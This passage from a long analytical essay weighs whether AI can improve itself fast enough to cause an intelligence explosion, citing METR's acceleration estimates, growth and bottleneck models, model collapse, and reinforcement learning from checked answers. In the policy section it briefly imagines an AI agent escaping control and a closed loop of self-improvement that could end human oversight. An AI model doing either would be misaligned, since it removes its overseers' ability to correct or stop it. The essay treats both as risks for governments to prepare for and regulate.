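According to the *Science* paper, intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and devise new goals. On its account, large models are fundamentally different, and "scaling" current designs with more data and computing power will not change this. Shalizi goes further in his commentary, writing that large models do not reason or plan, and do not have goals even in the way a thermostat does.

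Agents now in use meet much of this definition. A coding agent reads a program, changes it, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. It has a goal at least in the sense that a thermostat does, since a thermostat only acts to close the gap between a target and a reading. This holds even if the model has no goal without the software that keeps calling it, just as we say a thermostat has a goal although its thermometer alone has none. Such agents are no longer a marginal use of AI. Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

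The agents fall short of the definition in other ways. They set intermediate goals, but people still choose most of the final ones. They can revise a hypothesis during a task, but companies retrain large models only at long intervals, so an agent may not retain what it learns.

The claim about scaling may still be literally true, because developers did not rely on scale alone. They also gave models tools and used reinforcement learning to reward results, such as a correct answer. Shalizi's description of a model that reproduces the patterns of its training text therefore fits the first stage of training better than the later ones. But the *Science* paper used the claim about scaling to set agents aside as hypothetical future systems, and that use of the claim became outdated very quickly.

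### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also reject the idea that AI is like a new species, but they compare it to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. Their theory distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law: building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Diffusion tends to be slow because organisations have to change how they work. Farrell mentions their example of air traffic control, which still relies partly on mid-twentieth-century technology.

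Narayanan (2026) added an explicit exception to the thesis in a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that the framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. In September, he responded to a chart of how far Anthropic had automated its work by warning against confusing the automation of tasks with the automation of a whole process, or either of these with faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion. He noted that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code and still need engineers. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving them the essential work between tasks that is hard to specify.

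This is a fair description of software engineering so far. It is less secure as a forecast, because driving was also hard to specify until networks learned much of it from examples. The July version of the thesis also makes a large exception for the kind of discontinuity that Good and Kurzweil predicted, so it does not contradict them. But Narayanan separately believes that recursive self-improvement would not necessarily lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory, and this does contradict them.

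Farrell thinks the thesis explains too little about what AI will do to society. He also quotes the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who worries that the word "normal" implies that AI will behave in ways we already understand. From the opposite side, the forum post *ai is not normal technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true.

### Ideology and the "social singularity"

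Critics also attribute the singularity's popularity to wishful thinking. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues that the idea belongs to an ideology of technological salvation, which treats every problem as one for technology to solve, promises the industry endless growth and offers believers an escape from death. Farrell and Shalizi call the singularity a myth from 1990s science fiction and cite Becker to help explain why so many founders and funders of AI companies accepted it. Shalizi adds that otherwise numerate people slide from "this function increases" to "this function goes to infinity".

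This is a good reason to discount what an executive says about the singularity while raising money, but not a reason to think the forecast is false. Good published his argument in 1965, when there was no AI industry to profit from it. The argument is weakest on whether the gains will continue, and that does not depend on what anyone hopes. A company might also have a motive to dismiss the singularity, such as wanting the public to think of AI as an ordinary product that needs no special regulation.

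Belief in the singularity could have large effects even if it is false. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society that people cause by expecting the technological one. He models it on a bank run, in which depositors who wrongly believe that a bank will fail all withdraw their money and make it fail. Belief in a technological singularity might instead help prevent one, if fear led people to stop AI research. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and radicals who have lost work or independence because of it. The reaction would count as a social singularity only if it went beyond protest and was strong enough to redirect how people develop or govern AI.

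Jedlička's main historical examples do not quite fit. The Luddites broke machines that employers had already installed, so they were not reacting to a forecast. The Manhattan Project, which he mentions for another reason, is a better precedent because the United States began it largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first.

There are small signs of such behaviour today. Farrell and Shalizi report that, shortly after Donald Trump's re-election, one of them asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project for cutting the federal government, whether firing many expert employees would endanger national security. The person replied that it would not matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would then have to eliminate most of these jobs anyway. That year is almost over, and AI has not made such experts unnecessary. The conversation shows how someone can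 treat a forecast as a reason to act before the technology exists. It does not show why the government made its cuts, for which Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge many other causes.

### What each view would change in policy

People who take an intelligence explosion seriously want governments to prepare for one. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), two debaters estimated the chance of an explosion before 2029, with AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo put it at over 50%, and Ege Erdil at around 20%. They agreed that a serious plan is needed even at the lower probability, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary. The research organisation RAND recommends that the government keep its options open by learning to monitor advanced AI at home and abroad, developing technology for verifying agreements,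 and drawing up plans for a crisis, according to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*.

The same belief can also encourage a race. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) quotes Trump telling the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha argues that such language misdirects public concern and derails lawmaking.

Those who see AI as a social technology find useful precedents in the institutions that made earlier social technologies tolerable, such as editors, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance and securities regulators for markets. Farrell and colleagues want governments and researchers to ask who profits when a model distributes other people's writing cheaply, and whether reliance on a few models makes culture more uniform. Evans and colleagues want institutions for AI agents themselves. A court works because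 the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them, and AI agents could have similar roles. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm, though the audit would be less useful if both systems ran on the same model.

Most of these policies are compatible. A government can audit hiring algorithms while it negotiates a treaty. The *Science* paper argues that talk of AGI distracts from present problems. That may be true of public attention, but it isn't a reason for governments not to do both. The choice of view matters more for decisions that are hard to reverse. A government that dismisses its experts because AGI is near will struggle to replace them if the forecast is wrong, whereas one that keeps them when the forecast is right only wastes some salaries. Similarly, a government that assumes AI systems can never be agents may have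 no way to stop one that escapes control, while unnecessary precautions do comparatively little harm.

The opposing views come close to agreement on whether AI should improve itself without people. Narayanan thinks people can stay in control as long as they take part in enough stages of AI research, and that a closed loop without them could end that control. He considers such a loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. In a statement he quotes, OpenAI agreed that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely.

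## Whether self-improving AI can keep accelerating

A closed loop of AI systems building better AI systems could speed up for years, or it could use up the easy improvements and slow down. Thorstad gives five reasons to expect a slowdown. The most general is that anyone who predicts an explosion bears the burden of proof, because very few things have grown so fast for so long. It was fair to ask for that proof in 2024, when there was little evidence on whether AI was speeding up AI research. Some measurements now exist, so his case depends more on the other four reasons.

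### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. A 2020 paper he cites, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found this pattern in computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity, or progress per unit of research effort, fell eighteen-fold, and Moore's law continued only because companies put in about eighteen times as much effort.

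Returns on research fell even more in medicine, where American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. In farming, rich countries raised research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad expects AI researchers to meet the same difficulty, because new discoveries become scarcer no matter who is looking for them.

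These figures show that research gets harder, but not that self-improving AI would slow down. When AI does the research that improves it, each success also adds to the supply of researchers, because a more efficient program can do more research on the same chips, whereas a better drug does not discover other drugs. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of research.

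### A model of the loop

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software and the stock of chips is fixed. Let S be the efficiency of the software and R all the research done so far. If S doubles, the same chips do research twice as fast. Let r be the number of doublings in efficiency that each doubling of R buys. Then

S ∝ R^r and dR/dt ∝ S

To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the research now goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

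2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If the first doubling takes six months, other values of r give these results:

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 7.2 years | 27 years |

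With r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 55 months. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take three years at r = 1.2 and a generation at r = 0.7.

Research productivity falls in both cases. Even with r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.8 times as much research as the one before. So Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but an explosion can still happen if they don't get harder to find too quickly.

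His own example shows this clearly. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they doubled about 21 times, while an eighteen-fold rise in research effort is a little over four doublings. When effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so r is about 5, far above the threshold. Chip progress did not explode because chips were not designing chips, and because chip research also needs factories and instruments that better chips do not supply.

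For AI software, r is much harder to estimate. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that Ege Erdil and colleagues examined the evidence in 2024 and found that r could be above 1, though the evidence was imperfect and varied between fields. Even a modest error can move the estimate across the threshold of 1. No program can become infinitely efficient, so r must eventually fall below 1, and Thorstad suspects that researchers may already be near the best achievable algorithms for some tasks. But if r stayed at 1.2 for only ten doublings, AI would still change enormously before progress slowed.

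### Computing power as a bottleneck

The model assumes that AI research needs only researchers. Thorstad objects that the slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. If AI does nine tenths of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process goes only ten times as fast. If AI does that nine tenths ten times as fast, the whole process goes about five times as fast.

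He adds that hardware is approaching physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together makes circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits restrict the computing power available for the experiments AI researchers need to test their ideas, though they would not directly stop a loop that improves software on existing chips.

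Whitfill and Wu ask how far thinking can replace experiments. They combine research computing, K, and mental labour by people or AI, L, in a standard economic formula:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective research effort and γ is the weight of computing. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The formula has no value at σ = 1, where K^γ × L^(1−γ) takes its place. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, adding labour without any computing multiplies research effort as follows:

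| σ | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

When σ is 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers would only double the effort, because they would be waiting for the same computers. Effort always has such a ceiling when σ is below 1, so an explosion on fixed hardware would require ideas to get easier to find as research went on. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to exceed 1, as in the first model. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2.

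To estimate σ, they studied how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) changed their mix of staff and computing between 2014 and 2024 as relative prices changed. Computing became much cheaper compared with wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This suggests that computing and labour can easily replace each other, with an estimated σ of 2.58.

Their alternative version counts only experiments close to the size of the largest current models, because what works in a small model may fail in a big one. As the largest models grew, these experiments quickly became more expensive relative to wages. The companies nevertheless devoted a growing share of spending to them, which suggests that they could not do without them. The estimate was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value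 of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates imply opposite answers, and the data cannot show which is right. There are only 27 annual observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing, a ratio taken from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they admit that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the result enormously, which should not have happened if the first estimate had the right form.

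Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a trial with a thousandth of the computing is good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the computing needed for one large trial. AI systems that became better than people at extrapolating from small trials could keep easing the bottleneck. But Whitfill has pointed out that σ might fall as the industry grows, in which case an explosion could begin but not last.

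### AI's effect on AI research so far

Early signs of AI speeding up its own development were small. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that in 2025 found ways to shorten language model training by 1%. Halving the training time would take about seventy such improvements.

In the autumn of 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a much larger estimate. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing and staffing. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which puts models on a common scale of ability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR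 guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate is less certain than the interval implies. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at 80%. METR is confident, however, that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

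In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if the estimate is right. A model's ability depends on both training compute and software quality, so if compute grows at its old rate, doubling the overall pace requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, with σ = 1. Effort then rises only as the square root of labour, so AI must be multiplying labour by four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate of the multiplier to roughly ten. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

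Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which agrees surprisingly well but is weak confirmation. In an earlier review of Anthropic's evidence, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample and question framing, and noted that people struggle to give calibrated estimates of how much AI helps them.

If METR and Cotra are roughly right, the results support both sides. A tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace, which is the kind of diminishing return Thorstad predicted. But if σ were close to zero, the extra labour would have achieved almost nothing unless computing for experiments had also grown faster. Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. Under her assumption that σ = 1, the compounding is harder to sustain than it sounds, because on fixed hardware r would have to exceed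 2. More computing would relax that requirement, but laboratories cannot buy it as quickly as they can copy a program.

The companies themselves expect self-improvement to speed up. According to Axios, Anthropic said in August that Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Jeff Dean was leaving his post as Google's chief scientist to found Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI designs. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which is twice the fastest earlier pace, with the doubling plausibly due to AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed a related early-warning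 threshold, though it agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

The companies making these statements gain from appearing to lead, and a company also has to warn investors in its filing about what might happen. METR's access makes its estimate better evidence than the statements alone, even with the redactions.

### Rising scores and the trouble with scales

METR also measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. An Anthropic essay reposted by 53AI cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. By November, METR researchers were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. If the best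 models can complete nearly all the tasks in a test, the test cannot show whether progress is still speeding up.

Tests that still have room for higher scores do show acceleration, but it began before AI could do much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, including a hyperbola, to four measures of ability, and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The exception was a measure that gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The best description overall was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Several other accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well, so the data do not establish which growth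 law is correct.

The three measures that sped up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so they may exaggerate progress in fields where it cannot. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. People invented those models, so a single human invention can make a curve steeper for two years without any self-improvement. A steeper curve alone is therefore not enough to infer that AI is improving itself.

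Thorstad's remaining reason for doubt is that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains. But the chess result depends on the rating scale, which is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so if a player gains 400 points every decade, her rating rises linearly but her odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of ten each decade.

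Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, generalises this objection. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but nobody has a scale on which one point is always the same amount of ability. This counts equally against Thorstad's claim that intelligence grows sublinearly and against treating "twice as fast" on AECI as a fact about intelligence itself, since stretching or compressing the top of the scale would change the number.

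### Anthropic's December figures

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for tracking pretraining loss, a measure that does not depend on which test questions are chosen. This loss reflects how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word or fragment that came next. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right word or fragment, and 0.76 to 47%.

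*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) shows that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At that rate, a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in under five years. Zero would mean perfect prediction, which is impossible for text that people have not yet decided how to write, so the decline must slow. Ability could still keep rising, since a small gain in prediction might reflect a large gain in understanding.

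Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with his company's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of his figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
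|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean a sevenfold acceleration in ability, and a company could keep its loss constant while its models improved quickly. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, yet o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text much better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The scores of three Claude Sonnet models with nearly equal loss rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Kaplan also warns that developers can shift the loss by changing how they train or test a model. Because each company measures loss on its own code, one can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not their levels.

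Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, disclosed at the same time that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and often far fewer. This suggests that better software and data are driving the improvement more than size is, as a software loop would require. The disclosure does not show how much computing the experiments behind those models used, the quantity on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree.

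### Acceleration in the economy

These figures don't measure economic growth. The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for an economic singularity, in which computing replaces other inputs so well that growth keeps accelerating. If one were near, productivity growth should be rising, owners of capital should receive a growing share of income, and information technology should make up a growing share of spending and investment. Nordhaus concluded in 2021 that such a singularity was not near.

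Investment now looks more like his singularity than it did then. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Private investment in everything else has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. But investment can rise because people expect a transformation that never comes, as it did in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s.

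The effect on output is small so far. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026 data-centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American GDP. The boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of higher share prices.

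This calculation covers only the effects of spending, not whether AI makes workers more productive. Furman believes it is beginning to, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also find a small effect so far, and attribute the recent rise in productivity growth mainly to causes that predate generative AI. According to 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, Furman predicted in July that productivity growth would rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Output per hour doubles in 28 years at 2.5%, and in a little over seven at 10%. Furman thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well, so existing models could raise productivity further even if nobody improved them.

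Nordhaus's productivity test therefore gives no sign of an economic singularity, although it would detect one only late. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector that can grow as fast as computing and a physical sector that must grow more slowly. If the two sectors depend on each other, additional intelligence adds less and less until the physical sector catches up. The mathematics is the same as for Whitfill and Wu's bottleneck, with factories and building sites in place of experiments.

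The physical sector could also hold back AI itself. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that the planned American data centres would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, about 3.6% of GDP a year, which is a larger share than canals, railways or electrification took. Five of the biggest technology companies invested just over $400 billion in 2025 and are projected to invest $800 billion or more in 2026, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. Two more doublings would bring their investment to $3.2 trillion, nearly a tenth of American GDP. Computing for AI can't keep growing at that pace for long, so sustained acceleration would have to come increasingly from software.

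### Telling a burst from sustained acceleration

The obvious test is to time successive doublings. In the simple model, if the first takes six months, the first three take 16 months with r = 1.2 and 25 months with r = 0.7. With r = 1.2, each doubling is only 11% shorter than the last. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the current speed-up is too wide to detect a change that small, so one more year of similar data would not be enough. The doublings would also have to be measured in something with a natural unit, such as the number of operations needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability, which halves each time efficiency doubles.

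Comparing progress with the labour that AI contributes would help even more. If AI's contribution grows from the equivalent of ten researchers for each human one to a hundred, while models keep improving at twice the old pace, the extra labour is only offsetting harder ideas or scarce computing, and the pace will drop when the labour stops growing. If the pace rises to four or five times the old rate without a matching rise in computing, the extra labour is more than offsetting those obstacles. Laboratories could measure AI's contribution better than a survey does by giving some teams an older model and comparing the teams' results.

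They could also vary the computing power teams have for experiments. If teams with the same AI systems and half the computing power make nearly as much progress, thinking can replace experiments and Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate is closer to the truth. If their progress falls by half, faster AI researchers will mostly wait for computers. Companies already have much of the necessary data, but a competitor could also use it if it were published. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting so much of METR's report.

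## Whether AI can go beyond the human work it is built from

To keep improving itself, AI must at some point produce something that was not in its training material, which comes mainly from people. This dependence could mean that a model can imitate and speed up human work but never exceed it. Human work could also be only a starting point, as textbooks are for a mathematician.

Critics often say that AI models can't go beyond human work because they can only recombine it. But if recombining includes working out consequences, a machine that only recombines could still discover a great deal of mathematics. The usual axioms of arithmetic fit on a page, and every theorem that follows from them is in a sense already contained in them. To describe a real limit, critics would have to make the stricter claim that a system that learned from people could not reliably find correct answers that no person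 had found, and evidence can count for or against that claim.

### What people supply

Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of which people wrote for other purposes. Human ratings come next. In 2022 OpenAI described how about 40 contractors had helped to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. They wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own answers from best to worst. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B was

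P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores one point higher, raters are expected to prefer it 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88% of the time. OpenAI then trained the language model to earn high scores, which extended the contractors' judgements to prompts the contractors had never seen. Raters preferred the resulting model to the original GPT-3 even when the original was more than a hundred times as large.

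People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, so training a model on their ratings doesn't limit it to their own level. But raters cannot reward a quality they cannot recognise. A rater who cannot follow the proofs being compared, for example, may choose the one that looks more convincing.

Pay for this work varies enormously. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and abuse, while OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. As models improved, companies needed people who could catch subtler mistakes. In September 2025 Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 generalist annotators and said it would increase its number of specialist tutors tenfold. A month later Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to help train its models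 in financial work. Babbage advised factory owners to buy each grade of skill separately, as these companies do.

Mercor, which recruits experts for AI companies, said in October 2025 that it had over 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $1.5 million a day in total, at an average of more than $85 an hour. That is about 17,600 hours of work a day, or a little over half an hour per contractor, so most of them probably work only occasionally. Nobody has a reliable count of data workers worldwide. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that between 154 million and 435 million people did online gig work, but the share of them who do data work is unknown.

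Experts now also write tasks and the criteria for grading them. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 206 tasks, produced with 14 specialised data companies, in fields such as chip design, law and biology. Each task takes scarce expertise to write, but developers can reuse it for every new model.

### Training on a model's own output

Pasquinelli thinks AI will always need new material from people. The best-known evidence for this is in a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this degradation "model collapse".

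Models trained on the output of earlier models lose variety partly because a finite sample leaves out rare cases. Suppose each generation fits a bell curve to 100 numbers drawn from the previous generation's curve, and estimates the variance by averaging squared distances from the sample mean. The expected variance then falls by 1% each generation, so after 100 generations about 37% of it remains. Unusual values disappear first, and later generations can't recover them because each is fitted only to the output of the one before.

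Shumailov's models degraded much less when 10% of the original text stayed in the training data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then studied what happens when developers add each generation's output to the existing data and throw nothing away. For linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data, they could work out the answer exactly. If the first model's error is E, replacing the data every time raises the error to nE after n generations. Accumulating the data keeps it below

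E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten generations, the error is 10E in one version and at most 1.55E in the accumulated version. The accumulated version's error never exceeds about 1.65E, however long the process continues. Experiments with language and image models showed the same pattern.

Developers can easily avoid the extreme form of collapse, because they have no reason to delete the human writing they already hold. But keeping that writing only stops models from getting worse. A model can improve by learning from its own output only if something separates the good output from the bad. If a model solves a problem once in fifty attempts and a program can identify the correct solution, the developer can discard the other 49 and train the model on an example far better than its average attempt.

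### Learning from checked answers

In a game, a program can check its results against the rules. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing itself, and after nine hours of training it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, by 28 wins to none with 72 draws. Researchers later extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were rare in human games and showed four grandmasters positions illustrating them. Afterwards, the grandmasters solved similar positions better. People had supplied the rules and the learning algorithm, but in this case they learned about chess from the machine.

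The Chinese company DeepSeek applied the same principle to language models in January 2025. It took a model that had learned to predict text and gave it problems in mathematics and programming, without showing it worked solutions at this stage. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote a group of answers to each problem. A program then rewarded answers that were correct and laid out in the required format. Leaving the format aside, each answer gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its advantage is

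A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the words in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less so. DeepSeek's model went from solving 15.6% of the problems in a difficult American school competition to 71.0%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to go back over its steps, although nobody had trained it on examples of this.

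People still wrote the problems, the answer key and the text the model first learned from. The method can only reinforce what a model already does at least occasionally. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

This led to a dispute in 2025 about whether such training adds abilities or merely brings out those already in the base model. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University allowed models many attempts at each problem. A model that succeeds with probability p on one attempt succeeds at least once in k independent attempts with probability

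1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 1% of the time, and after further training it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. On a single attempt at each problem, the average success rate is 3% for the base model and 45% for the trained model. If each model gets 256 attempts per problem and needs to succeed only once, the averages are 96% for the base model and 50% for the trained model. Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in several families of models and concluded that training had made them more reliable but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

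Another experiment that year, by Rulin Shao and colleagues, also supported this view. Training one mathematics model with random rewards raised its test score by 21 points, compared with 29 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from habits the model already had. The effect mostly did not appear in other families of models.

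On the other side, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks, and it learned to solve some logic puzzles that its base model had failed on every attempt. Allowing many attempts can also make a base model look more capable than it is. Answers in the school competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

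The distinction between drawing out an ability a model already has and giving it a new one matters less for long pieces of reasoning. If a proof needs 100 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will find the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model will find the proof in 37% of attempts. The base model arguably had the ability all along, but it would succeed too rarely for anyone to observe this in the lifetime of the universe, so its existing abilities set no useful limit on what training can achieve.

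### The unit distance problem

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence of models exceeding existing human work, because a model cannot copy a new proof from its training text. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced along a line give n − 1 pairs, a square grid gives nearly 2n, and a grid with a carefully chosen scale gives more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Specifically, for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

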